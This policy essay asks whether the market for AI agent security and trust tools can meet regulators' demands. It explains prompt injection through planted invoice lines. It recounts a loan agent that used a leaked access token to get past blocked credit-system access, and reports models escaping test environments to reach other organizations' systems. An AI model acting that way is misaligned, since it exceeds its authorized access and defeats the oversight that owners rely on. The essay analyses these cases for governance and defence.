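# Can Competition Among Makers of AI Agent Trust Tools Supply the Safety Regulators Would Demand?

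## Agent trust tools, their buyers, and the argument that the market will suffice

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions, such as running code or moving money, with little human supervision. Most agents in use in 2026 consist of a large language model connected to other software, such as email, databases and payment systems. The company that trains the model is the developer (e.g. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google), and the company that puts the agent to work is the deployer (e.g. a bank, hospital or retailer). Deployers worry about what their agents will do, and a young industry sells them trust tools, products that verify, log, test or limit what an agent does.

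Governments have the same worry on a larger scale. A regulator would have much less to do if competition among toolmakers produced the safeguards it would otherwise have to order. Whether competition does this depends partly on how the tools work and partly on which losses concern the buyers.

### A finance agent with credentials

Najwa Aaraj, who runs a research institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a finance agent that works inside a company's ERP system, the software in which a business keeps its accounts, orders and suppliers (Aaraj, 2026, *Technology Innovation Institute*). The agent can update vendor records and route payments. To do this it needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that other software accepts as permission to act. If the records include suppliers' bank accounts and the agent gets an account number wrong, it sends money to the wrong place, whereas somebody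 will usually notice and correct the same mistake in a chatbot's answer.

An attacker can cause that without breaking into anything. In *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026), Kunal Anand, chief product officer of the network security company F5, explains that the attacker hides an instruction in something ordinary that the agent will process, such as a calendar invite. For the finance agent, it could be a line in an invoice asking for the supplier's bank details to be changed. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text. The agent is allowed to read invoices, edit vendor records and send payments, so it can carry out the theft without exceeding its permissions.

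Things can go wrong with no attacker at all. Computer Weekly's *How IAM providers are preparing for agentic AI* has a story from an executive at SailPoint, a company that sells identity software, about a bank that used a group of agents to process loans. One helper agent could not get into the credit-checking system and reported this. The supervising agent, which had a target of three minutes per application, did not accept the answer. The helper then searched the internet, found an access token that a developer had left in a code repository by accident, and ran the check with it. (This is a vendor's anecdote about an unnamed bank, so it shows the kind of failure and not how common it is.)

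Agents can also fail in more ordinary ways. Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey of research on the subject, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, points out that an agent's work can continue after the conditions under which someone approved it have changed. For example, a manager might withdraw approval while a payment is in the queue, or the bank's confirmation might fail to arrive, so the agent tries again and pays the supplier twice. More generally, the survey notes that a user states a goal and the agent chooses the steps. In conventional software the steps are fixed in the code, so a company can decide in advance what each one may access, but it gives an agent authority before it knows what steps the agent will take.

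### What each kind of tool does to the agent

Identity and authorization tools establish who an agent is and what it may do. Many companies give an agent a service account, the kind of login they use for background programs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this goes badly because the credentials last for years, sit in configuration files, carry standing permissions and are never reviewed. An executive at Okta, another identity vendor, told Computer Weekly that with such accounts it is almost impossible to connect what an agent did to the person who called it. It is better to delegate limited authority to the agent. The finance agent would hold a token that expires soon and names the employee it acts for, the task, the tools and types of action allowed, the places it may send data, and a budget. A token to pay this week's approved invoices would then be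 useless for opening the payroll database. Some designs go further and give the service credentials to an intermediary instead of the agent, which carries out only the operation the user approved.

Gateways and runtime limits act when the agent tries to do something. A gateway stands between the agent and its tools and controls which ones the agent can reach. Many gateways are built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Runtime platforms find the agents running in a company, watch them, and block actions that break a rule. A rule for the finance agent might hold any payment above $10,000 until a person approves it. ToolFence, a research system described by Zhou and Zhang, allows finer rules. It checks where the sensitive values in an action came from, so a company could require account numbers to come from the approved vendor file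 and never from an invoice. That rule would stop the hidden instruction described above even if the agent tried to follow it.

These limits work only where the tool can monitor the agent and intervene. Zenity, the company F5 is buying, works out what each agent is supposed to be doing, but can enforce its rules only as far as each platform's integrations allow. F5 sits in the path of the traffic but lacks Zenity's information about what the agents should be doing. The most drastic runtime limit is a switch that stops the agent. CrowdStrike, one of the largest security companies, announced one in November 2026 that sits outside the model so the agent cannot alter it.

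Filters screen the text that goes into and comes out of a model for prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), leaks of private data and unsafe output. A filter might recognize the planted line in the invoice and remove it. An invoice whose only flaw is a false account number is harder to catch, because nothing in its wording is suspicious.

Audit and observability tools record what the agent did, step by step. They let the company find out afterwards which invoice led to the payment and show an auditor or a court what happened, but they don't stop the payment. Aaraj complains that ordinary logs are often partial, scattered or impossible to validate, and that a written policy is no evidence that the agent followed it. Stronger versions add cryptography. A hash-chained log, for instance, includes a fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so nobody can change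 an old entry without detection. Hardware attestation lets an outsider confirm that the software running was the approved version.

Red-team testing means attacking the agent on purpose, usually before it starts work. Dreadnode's product runs more than 100 known attack methods against a model or agent and ranks the weaknesses by severity (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). The finance agent would face a batch of poisoned invoices, and its owner would learn how many of them worked. Testing known attacks reveals little about attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

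### The market in late 2026

The most detailed count comes from a directory, Agent Security Index (2026), which listed 102 tools in six categories on November 20, 2026. Of these, 28 had been bought by another company or belonged to a parent company. The directory's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) gives ownership and prices by category for a slightly earlier date, when the list was shorter.

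| Category | Tools listed, Nov 20 | With an acquisition record, Oct 24 | No public price recorded, Oct 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime security | 23 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Filters | 17 | 6 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| MCP gateways and scanners | 17 | 1 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Identity and authorization | 16 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Red-team testing | 16 | 4 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Audit and observability | 13 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
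| All | 102 | 23 of 83 | 38 of 83 |

This list comes from one publisher and counts products, not sales, so a free library that one person maintains has the same weight as a module from CrowdStrike. At least one entry, the filter LLM Guard, is an archived project no longer in development. The runtime category almost doubled in four weeks, probably more because the directory added existing products than because many new ones launched. The facts come largely from the vendors' own sites, and the directory had published no test results of its own.

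The directory lists every purely open-source tool as free. Of the other 62 tools in October, 38 (61%) had no verified price in the directory. Among the commercial red-teaming services named in Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026), only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, which are $149 and $1,499 a month for its paid plans. For most of the others, deployers have to ask a salesperson for the price before they can compare.

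Large security companies are buying the specialists. Of the 23 acquisition records in October, 14 dated from 2026. In November CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode for a reported $95 million and Fiddler, a maker of audit tools, for a reported $400 million. Three weeks later it agreed to buy Zscaler, a network security company, for $43.9 billion in stock. In *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*, Otto (2026) connects the deal with CrowdStrike's wish for a larger role in securing agents. F5's purchase of Zenity followed on December 3. Zscaler already owns SPLX, so if CrowdStrike completes its purchases, it will own two of the six commercial red-teaming services in the directory's comparison, Dreadnode and SPLX.

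Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, expects more of this. Interviewed for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), he predicted that several categories would become features of larger platforms and said standalone detection of prompt injection was "on borrowed time". He expects the tools that decide in real time what an agent may do to remain a separate market. When a larger company absorbs a product, buyers may no longer be able to get it separately. Cisco bought the identity company Astrix in 2026, and according to Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026), Astrix no longer sells new standalone licenses.

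New companies are still entering the market. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AIR Security launched publicly in September with $50 million in funding and a firewall that checks agents' add-ons for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. Mint Security followed on December 1 with $35 million to find, monitor and block risky agent actions, according to *Mint Security raises $35M to stop AI agents going off script* (Stanciuc, 2026).

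Cloud and model companies also sell checks on their own agents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each offer a platform for building agents and a filter that screens the agents' inputs and outputs. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, a popular red-teaming tool, and has worked with the security company Tenable on a tool that vets open-source agents and their add-ons. Tenable announced that tool in *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector* (Beblow, 2026). A developer knows its own model better than any outsider, and a built-in check is easy to switch on. But a deployer that relies on one is trusting the seller to assess its own product, and Aaraj argues that no single cloud provider or developer should be the sole authority on whether an agent can be trusted.

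The buyer is usually the deployer's chief information security officer. Aaraj expects demand for independent evidence to be strongest among banks, hospitals, government agencies, defense organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, some of which must also keep records by law. Many companies have bought little so far. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), a marketing post from a market-research firm, reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents and 35% could not shut down a rogue agent. It gives no sample sizes, and IDC sells advice to security leaders, so the figures suggest unmet demand but should not be treated as measurements.

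The sellers' promises suggest that buyers want benefits they can see in their own accounts. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, presents the stop switch as a way to run more agents, because the surer a company is that it can stop any of them, the more it can put to work. Care advises founders to tell customers, with numbers, how a product reduces losses, saves analysts' hours or closes an audit finding.

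### Three kinds of harm

Liability-relevant harm is the part of a loss that the deployer or developer would bear through damage, lawsuits, fines or lost customers. External harm is the part that falls on people outside the transaction and that nobody charges to those who caused it. Catastrophic harm is harm so large, or so widely spread, that those who caused it could not pay for most of it. The first two terms classify harm by who ends up paying, and the third by its size relative to what the responsible companies own.

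Suppose the finance agent refunds $4,000 to a customer who was owed $400. The deployer loses $3,600, less whatever it recovers, and nobody else loses anything, so all of the harm is liability-relevant.

Suppose the agent leaks the customer database. The deployer pays for the investigation, the lawyers, and perhaps a fine, and it loses some business. Those costs are liability-relevant. Customers have to replace cards and dispute charges, and a few lose money to fraudsters a year later without ever learning how the fraudsters got their details. Some customers may recover part of their losses in court, and the rest is external. The split depends heavily on the law and on how easily a victim can trace the damage, so the same leak could be mostly liability-relevant in one country and mostly external in another.

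In the third case, an agent attacks a power grid. An outsider might have hijacked a deployer's agent, or the agent might have gone beyond its task, as the loan agent did. (IDC's post mentions press reports from 2026 that one AI lab's agents attacked another company's systems, though IDC had not verified them.) Say the blackout costs $50 billion and the responsible company is worth $2 billion. Even if a court holds the company liable for everything, it can pay only $2 billion before it goes bankrupt. Unless some other responsible party can pay, the hospitals, factories and households that lost power bear at least $48 billion of the loss. So most of a catastrophic harm is external, even where the law is strict and the courts work perfectly.

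### The argument that the market will suffice

The optimistic argument is that deployers, shopping in their own interest, will end up with the protection a regulator would have demanded, including protection against the blackout. It draws on four premises:

- Demand: firms pay for safety in proportion to the harm at stake.
- Overlap: tools bought to prevent ordinary losses also cut catastrophic risk.
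- Visible quality: buyers can tell good tools from bad ones.
- Honest checkers: where buyers can't tell, certifiers (third parties that examine a product or company and vouch for it) or insurers can.

The argument does not need all four. Demand and overlap are alternative explanations of why anyone would pay for protection against a catastrophe. If demand holds, a deployer whose agent could black out a region buys far more protection than one whose agent could only issue a wrong refund. If demand fails, overlap may still provide some. A company that limits its finance agent to the vendor file to avoid losing money also restricts an attacker who hopes to use the agent to get into other systems. This reduction in catastrophic risk, called spillover, comes at no extra cost with a tool bought for another reason.

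Money spent on tools that don't work protects nobody, however, so the argument also needs a reason to think that the good tools win. Visible quality and honest checkers are alternatives here. Either the security officer can see that one filter stops most planted instructions while another stops few, or someone whose judgment the officer can rely on finds out. The whole condition is then:

(demand or overlap) and (visible quality or honest checkers)

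The argument holds if at least one premise in each pair is true, and fails otherwise. Demand and honest checkers would be enough, for example, as would overlap and visible quality. Each of the four premises can also be partly true. Firms may pay for some of the harm at stake, and buyers may be able to judge audit logs better than filters.

The two pairs also have to be compatible. If the first half of the argument rests on overlap, a buyer only needs to judge how well a tool prevents ordinary losses, such as misdirected payments, and a company that processes thousands of invoices a month will collect evidence on that fairly quickly. If it rests on demand alone, the buyer or the checker must judge how well a tool would prevent a disaster that may never have happened to any of the vendor's customers.

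## What regulators ask for, and how much of it the tools provide

We can't know what regulators would have demanded of a market they left alone. The nearest substitute is a list of the duties governments had enacted by December 2026, plus the more detailed proposals then under discussion. Some of those duties may do little for safety, and the list surely omits others that would do a lot. But it is public and specific, and nobody wrote it to suit the makers of trust tools.

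Some duties fall on deployers and others on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Deployers buy most of the trust tools, so the market is less likely to supply what developers need to meet their duties.

### What deployers have to do

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies most of its rules only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and safety components of the electricity supply. The loan-processing agent described earlier would be high-risk if it judged the creditworthiness of individuals. The finance agent that pays suppliers probably would not be, even though it could send large sums to a thief.

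Three articles of the Act cover ground that trust tools also cover:

- Article 12: a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help somebody spot a risk.
- Article 14: its design must let a person understand its limits, override its output and stop it.
- Article 26: the deployer must give the job of oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

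Articles 12 and 14 bind the provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds a loan agent on someone else's model is usually both provider and deployer.

None of this applies yet. The rules for uses such as lending and hiring were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved them to December 2, 2027. Those for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers will start on August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed two deadlines, and by October they had published only one standard, on quality management, so no vendor can yet promise a bank that its logs meet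 a European standard for logs.

Deployers who buy logging tools now are therefore buying them a year or more before the Act requires it. This is some evidence that the market can supply safety without a legal requirement, but it is limited because companies have known about the Act since 2024 and some are surely preparing for it. We can't tell from sales in 2026 what deployers would buy if they expected no law.

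In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance on agents but cannot force private companies to follow it. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure agents against threats such as hijacking. In February, NIST published a concept paper on how to identify an agent, limit its rights, connect its actions to the person it acts for, and log them. These topics closely match the identity products on sale. However, NIST develops its guidance with the industry that makes these products, which weakens the match as evidence that the market anticipated a regulator.

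### What frontier developers have to do

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate and secure them, reduce any risks they pose to society at large, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It also agrees to test for four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation. Signing the code, unlike following an official standard, does not create a legal presumption that the developer complies with the Act.

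California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 1, 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. It puts a number on catastrophe. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The frontier model must also have contributed in one of these ways:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
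- It carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The dollar threshold is fixed, so a $1 billion loss counts even if the developer could easily pay for it. The $50 billion blackout would probably count too, though perhaps because of its deaths and injuries rather than its cost. Much of the cost of a blackout is lost business, and the law counts only property damage toward the threshold.

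SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law sets no maximum level of risk and gives California no power to stop a release. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

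New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment the governor signed in March 2026 brought it close to the California law, partly by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power. Like the California law, it requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and New York's deadline for those reports is 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the state's financial regulator has broad authority to write further rules, so New York could tighten its requirements without passing another law.

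The federal government has asked for less. The order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It sets up a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the rest: developers may give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, and nothing in the order authorizes compulsory licensing. The details were due by August 1. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the government had still not published them, which left it unclear which models the arrangement covers. (Conner nevertheless calls it a de facto licensing system.)

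In September, six AI companies signed a safety accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord asks frontier developers for internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

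The most demanding proposal comes from a developer. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive of Anthropic outlines five elements for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in detail:

- a risk assessment each time a developer starts training a frontier model or puts one to work internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
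- compulsory tests by government agencies or private organizations they license, with power for the government to block both releases and internal use
- evaluators inside each company with "roughly employee-like access"
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself, such as a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry

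US legislation has largely stalled. Stanton reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, want to regulate AI, and quotes one academic who expects the administration to veto anything they pass.

### Ten duties and the tools on sale

The table compares ten of these duties with the six categories in Agent Security Index's directory. "Supplied" means a company could do most of what the duty requires with products on sale. "Partly supplied" means products do a useful part of the work, and the company has to find the rest elsewhere. "Not sold" means no product in the six categories does the main work, although a developer may do it in-house. These ratings are judgments about what vendors offer, and don't account for how well the products work or how many companies buy them.

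| Duty | Falls on | Source and status, December 2026 | Nearest tools | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the system's actions and keep the logs | Deployer | AI Act, from Dec 2027 | Audit and observability | Supplied |
| Identify each agent and limit its authority | Deployer | NIST, voluntary | Identity, MCP gateways | Supplied |
| Let a trained person override or stop the system | Deployer | AI Act, from Dec 2027 | Runtime security | Partly supplied |
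| Protect agents against hijacking | Deployer | NIST, voluntary | Filters, runtime security, red-team testing | Partly supplied |
| Report serious incidents | Both | Developers: AI Act and SB 53, in force; RAISE Act, from Jan 2027. Deployers: AI Act, from Dec 2027 | Audit and observability | Partly supplied |
| Secure the model's weights | Developer | AI Act, in force | Identity, plus general security products | Partly supplied |
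| Evaluate dangerous capabilities before release | Developer | AI Act, in force; code of practice, voluntary | Red-team testing | Partly supplied |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Developer | SB 53, in force; RAISE Act, from Jan 2027 | None | Not sold |
| Assess and oversee models used inside the company | Developer | Self-assessment: SB 53, in force. Outside oversight: Amodei, proposed | Runtime security, for monitoring only | Not sold |
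| Wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Developer | Amodei, proposed | None | Not sold |

The market does much better on the deployers' duties, partly because the table relies on a directory that lists tools made for deployers and omits developers' in-house work.

Several requirements are marked "partly supplied" because software cannot do all the work for the buyer. A runtime platform can hold a payment until somebody approves it, but the deployer has to provide a person who understands the payment and has the authority to refuse it. An audit tool can reconstruct an incident, but the company has to decide whether the law counts it as serious. Model weights are hard to protect because of who might attack them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns of well-resourced state actors and says that developers should protect their whole development environment against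 threats from inside and outside. A product that manages agents' logins does a small part of that.

### Action logs

Audit tools already do the recording, and keeping the records for six months only requires storage. In some respects the products go further than the AI Act. Deployers can buy tools that use hash chains or other methods to prove that nobody has edited a log, which the Act doesn't require. They can also buy tools that record the identities of the people involved, which the Act specifies only for certain biometric systems.

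With a good audit tool, the bank could reconstruct how its loan agent found and used the stray access token if the internet search and the credit check both passed through software the tool monitors. If the search went through an unmonitored browser, the log wouldn't show how the agent found the token. The bank would have to find this gap itself, because Article 12 sets out the purposes of logs without listing every event to record, and the standard that might list them doesn't exist yet.

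The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs is also too short for some harms. In the earlier example of a leaked customer database, fraudsters used some of the details a year later. A deployer that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them by then.

An attack on many companies at once is harder to see in any single log. If somebody sends the same poisoned invoice to 300 companies, each company's log contains one odd invoice, which may not be enough to alarm anybody. A vendor that monitors agents for many of the 300 might well notice the pattern, even though Article 12 doesn't require anyone to look for it. The optimistic argument works better for logging than for any other duty.

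### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Red-team products are easy to confuse with dangerous-capability evaluations because both involve pushing a model to do harmful things. A red-team product such as Dreadnode's tests whether an attacker can make an agent misbehave, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation tests what the model could do without restraints. Evaluators often start with a version that has few or no safeguards. They give it good tools and instructions, set it tasks such as breaking into a simulated company network or solving problems in a virus experiment, and compare the results with a threshold the developer chose beforehand.

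The difference matters because safeguards can fail. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to give instructions for making one, and someone who steals its weights can remove the refusals with further training.

A deployer can't do much of this with a tool it buys, because it normally gets the model after release, with the safeguards already attached. The row is marked "partly supplied" because red-team tools can test how well those safeguards hold, which the EU code also expects developers to do.

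Developers' own staff, a few specialist organizations and government institutes do the rest of the work. Several of the table's sources treat outside evaluators as scarce. The EU code, for example, generally requires independent evaluation but excuses a developer that has searched early and found nobody qualified. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework that would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory before release. It points out that the framework assumes an industry of private assessors "stood up from scratch", and that the government might do the job faster itself, with only about five frontier developers to assess. Anthropic, which would be one of the assessors' five or so customers, wants governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access to models.

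Some of this testing may never become an ordinary product. The benchmark in the June executive order is classified, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross its threshold. A private company couldn't sell that test without the government's cooperation.

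A compulsory test would not guarantee much either. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. So an understaffed regulator might add little to what developers already do.

### Models used inside the developer

Developers use new models internally before releasing them to customers, and they never release some models. The tools that deployers buy don't cover this internal use.

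Models have already caused trouble at this stage. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed cases in which models got out of their test environments. A bank's gateway or stop switch could not have prevented or stopped these incidents, because the developers were running the models themselves.

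The existing rules rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. In the EU, developers must report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty depends on one definition and that its scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month.

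A developer could monitor and stop its agents with the same runtime tools a bank uses, or build its own. But to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to use in-house, it needs the capability evaluations described above, and it has to act on the results even when it would rather use the model. A company that buys a monitor can also turn it off. Amodei's proposals would let evaluators observe from inside the company and give the government a veto, neither of which a developer gets by buying software.

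Developers supply some of this themselves, without a law requiring it. According to Stanton, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on future ones, and has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behavior matches what its makers intend). It has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei expects other companies to copy good practices because they compete with Anthropic for staff and sometimes for customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". If he is right, competition among developers produces some safety measures that would not appear in any directory of tools.

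But a company can drop a voluntary practice at any time, and Amodei himself warns that one developer defecting would be enough to put the public at risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that even the leader of this race is safe enough and calls Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate".

### Where the yardstick may be wrong

All of this assumes that regulators ask for the right things, and they may not. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus mostly postponed those demands. If so, a bank could skip some of the required work and be no less safe. Published frameworks are open to a similar doubt, since a developer can publish a long document about risk without changing its practices, and one without a published framework may still be careful.

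Regulators' choices can also make the market look better than it is. Suppose that a product asks a clerk to approve 400 payments a day. The company has human oversight on paper, but after a week or so the clerk may be approving everything unread. (Article 14 does say that overseers should be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, but awareness is not much help with 400 payments.)

The ten duties do not specifically require every useful protection. For example, a deployer could satisfy every row of the table without ToolFence's check on where account numbers come from, which would stop the invoice fraud.

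The waiting period is the most debatable of the missing items. Toolmakers can hardly sell a delay, and a delay reduces risk only if the developer uses the time to find and fix problems. It also postpones any benefits the model would bring.

One rough test of whether a gap matters is whether people who disagree about regulation still want it filled. Dangerous-capability evaluation does well on this test. The AI Act requires it, Amodei wants it compulsory in the United States, and a White House that dislikes regulation ordered a version of it for cyberattacks. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approves of that order's structure but objects that it is voluntary.

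Support for outside oversight of internal models is narrower. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to have an outside auditor review their controls, including those used during training, but none of the US measures in the table lets the government block a company's internal use of a model.

The agreement among these parties is a good reason to worry more about a shortage of capability evaluators than about a missing framework document. But they could all be wrong, and large developers may welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

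## Why companies pay mainly for losses they would bear

Toolmakers would probably develop more of the missing protections if enough customers would pay for them. The demand premise is that customers would, because firms pay for safety in proportion to the harm at stake. This is roughly true of harms that a company could afford to pay for. Once the harm exceeds what the company could pay, further increases give the company no more financial reason to prevent it.

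### What a safeguard is worth to its buyer

Suppose that an incident has a probability p of happening in a given year and does harm L, and that the company responsible has assets A. (A means everything its owners could lose, including the value of its future business.) The company can't pay out more than it has, so even if the law makes it pay for all the harm it causes, its expected loss is

p × min(L, A)

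where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two. The most it would rationally pay for a safeguard is the amount by which the safeguard lowers that expected loss. The expected loss to society is p × L, with no cap.

A hypothetical company has $2 billion in assets. It faces some risk of an ordinary incident, such as a batch of misdirected payments, and a tiny risk of a catastrophe.

| | Ordinary incident | Catastrophe |
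|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 2% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm | $20 million | $1 trillion |
| Most the company can lose | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Value to the company of halving the chance | $200,000 a year | $10,000 a year |
| Value to society of halving the chance | $200,000 a year | $5 million a year |

Halving the chance of the catastrophe is worth 25 times as much to society as halving the chance of the ordinary incident, but only a twentieth as much to the company. If a tool for either purpose cost $50,000 a year, the company would buy the one for the ordinary incident, which protects its payments. It would turn down the one for the catastrophe, even though the benefit to society would be worth 100 times the tool's price.

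Halving the chance of the catastrophe is worth 500 times as much to society as to the company. That ratio is L divided by A, so it doesn't depend on the probability, and better forecasts wouldn't change it. If new research showed that the catastrophe was ten times as likely, the company would pay up to $100,000 a year instead of $10,000, but the value to society would also rise tenfold, to $50 million.

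The incentive is even weaker for tools that make a catastrophe smaller rather than less likely. Suppose a stop switch would limit the harm to $100 billion. That would save society an average of $9 million a year but save the company nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call somebody "judgment proof" if they can't pay what a court orders them to. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such people behave. Somebody with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

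From society's point of view, the utility is wrong here both to build the plant and to run it carelessly. Trust tools address only the carelessness. Sometimes the best protection against an agent is not to give it the job, but vendors of trust tools earn nothing from recommending that.

In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses how much to spend on care, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but by less and less. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x) × L, where L is the harm from an accident. An injurer who cares only about average results, and whose assets, A, are smaller than L, minimizes x + p(x) × A instead. It therefore takes too little care, and none if its assets are small enough.

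That result holds under strict liability, where injurers pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires, which Shavell shows gives them a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose a court would accept the safeguard that halves the catastrophe risk as sufficient care. The invented company could then eliminate its whole expected liability of $20,000 a year, rather than half of it, by buying the safeguard, so it would pay up to that much for it.

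This makes a real difference if the harm is only a little larger than the company. For a $3 billion catastrophe with the same probability, halving the chance is worth $15,000 a year to society. The company would pay that much under the negligence rule, but only $10,000 under strict liability. For the $1 trillion catastrophe, the company would pay at most $20,000 under the negligence rule, far below the $5 million that halving the chance is worth to society. The rule also depends on courts knowing how much care is enough, which will be hard to judge for AI agents while the technical standards are missing.

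Being judgment proof also discourages companies from buying insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would go toward losses they would not otherwise have to pay. For the invented company, the share is 99.8%, because a fair premium for the catastrophe would be $10 million a year, while the owners' expected loss is $20,000 a year.

An inability to pay is one of four considerations that Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, uses to compare lawsuits after the fact with safety rules set in advance. They apply to agents roughly as follows:

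- Knowledge: a deployer usually knows more than a regulator about what its agents do, which favors liability. But intelligence agencies may know more than any deployer about weapons and cyberattacks.
- Ability to pay: this favors regulation wherever the harm could exceed the company's assets.
- Chance of a lawsuit: this favors regulation if victims can't find out who harmed them, as can happen after a data leak.
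- Administrative costs: these often favor liability, because courts have work to do only after something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator may have to inspect everybody.

Liability may well be enough for misdirected payments, then. The blackout is a much better candidate for regulation. In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983) similarly concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment "ought to be directly constrained in important ways". But regulators also make mistakes because they know too little about the risks. For that reason, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best.

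### How much a company would actually spend

The value of a safeguard sets an upper limit on spending, but the actual amount depends on how much protection each dollar buys. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a company deciding how much to spend on protecting a set of data. Its expected loss is the probability of an attack, times the probability that the attack succeeds, times the cost if it does. Spending more on security makes an attack less likely to succeed, but each dollar does less than the one before. The company should stop when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by exactly a dollar.

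Gordon and Loeb then assume particular formulas for how quickly security spending works. In one family of formulas, spending z reduces the probability that an attack succeeds from v to

v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how effective the money is. For this family and one other, they prove that the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. It is often much less. If β is 1, for example, it is at most 25%.

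With β = 1 and α = 0.00001 (a value from one of Gordon and Loeb's examples), the first $100,000 the invented company spends would halve its risk.

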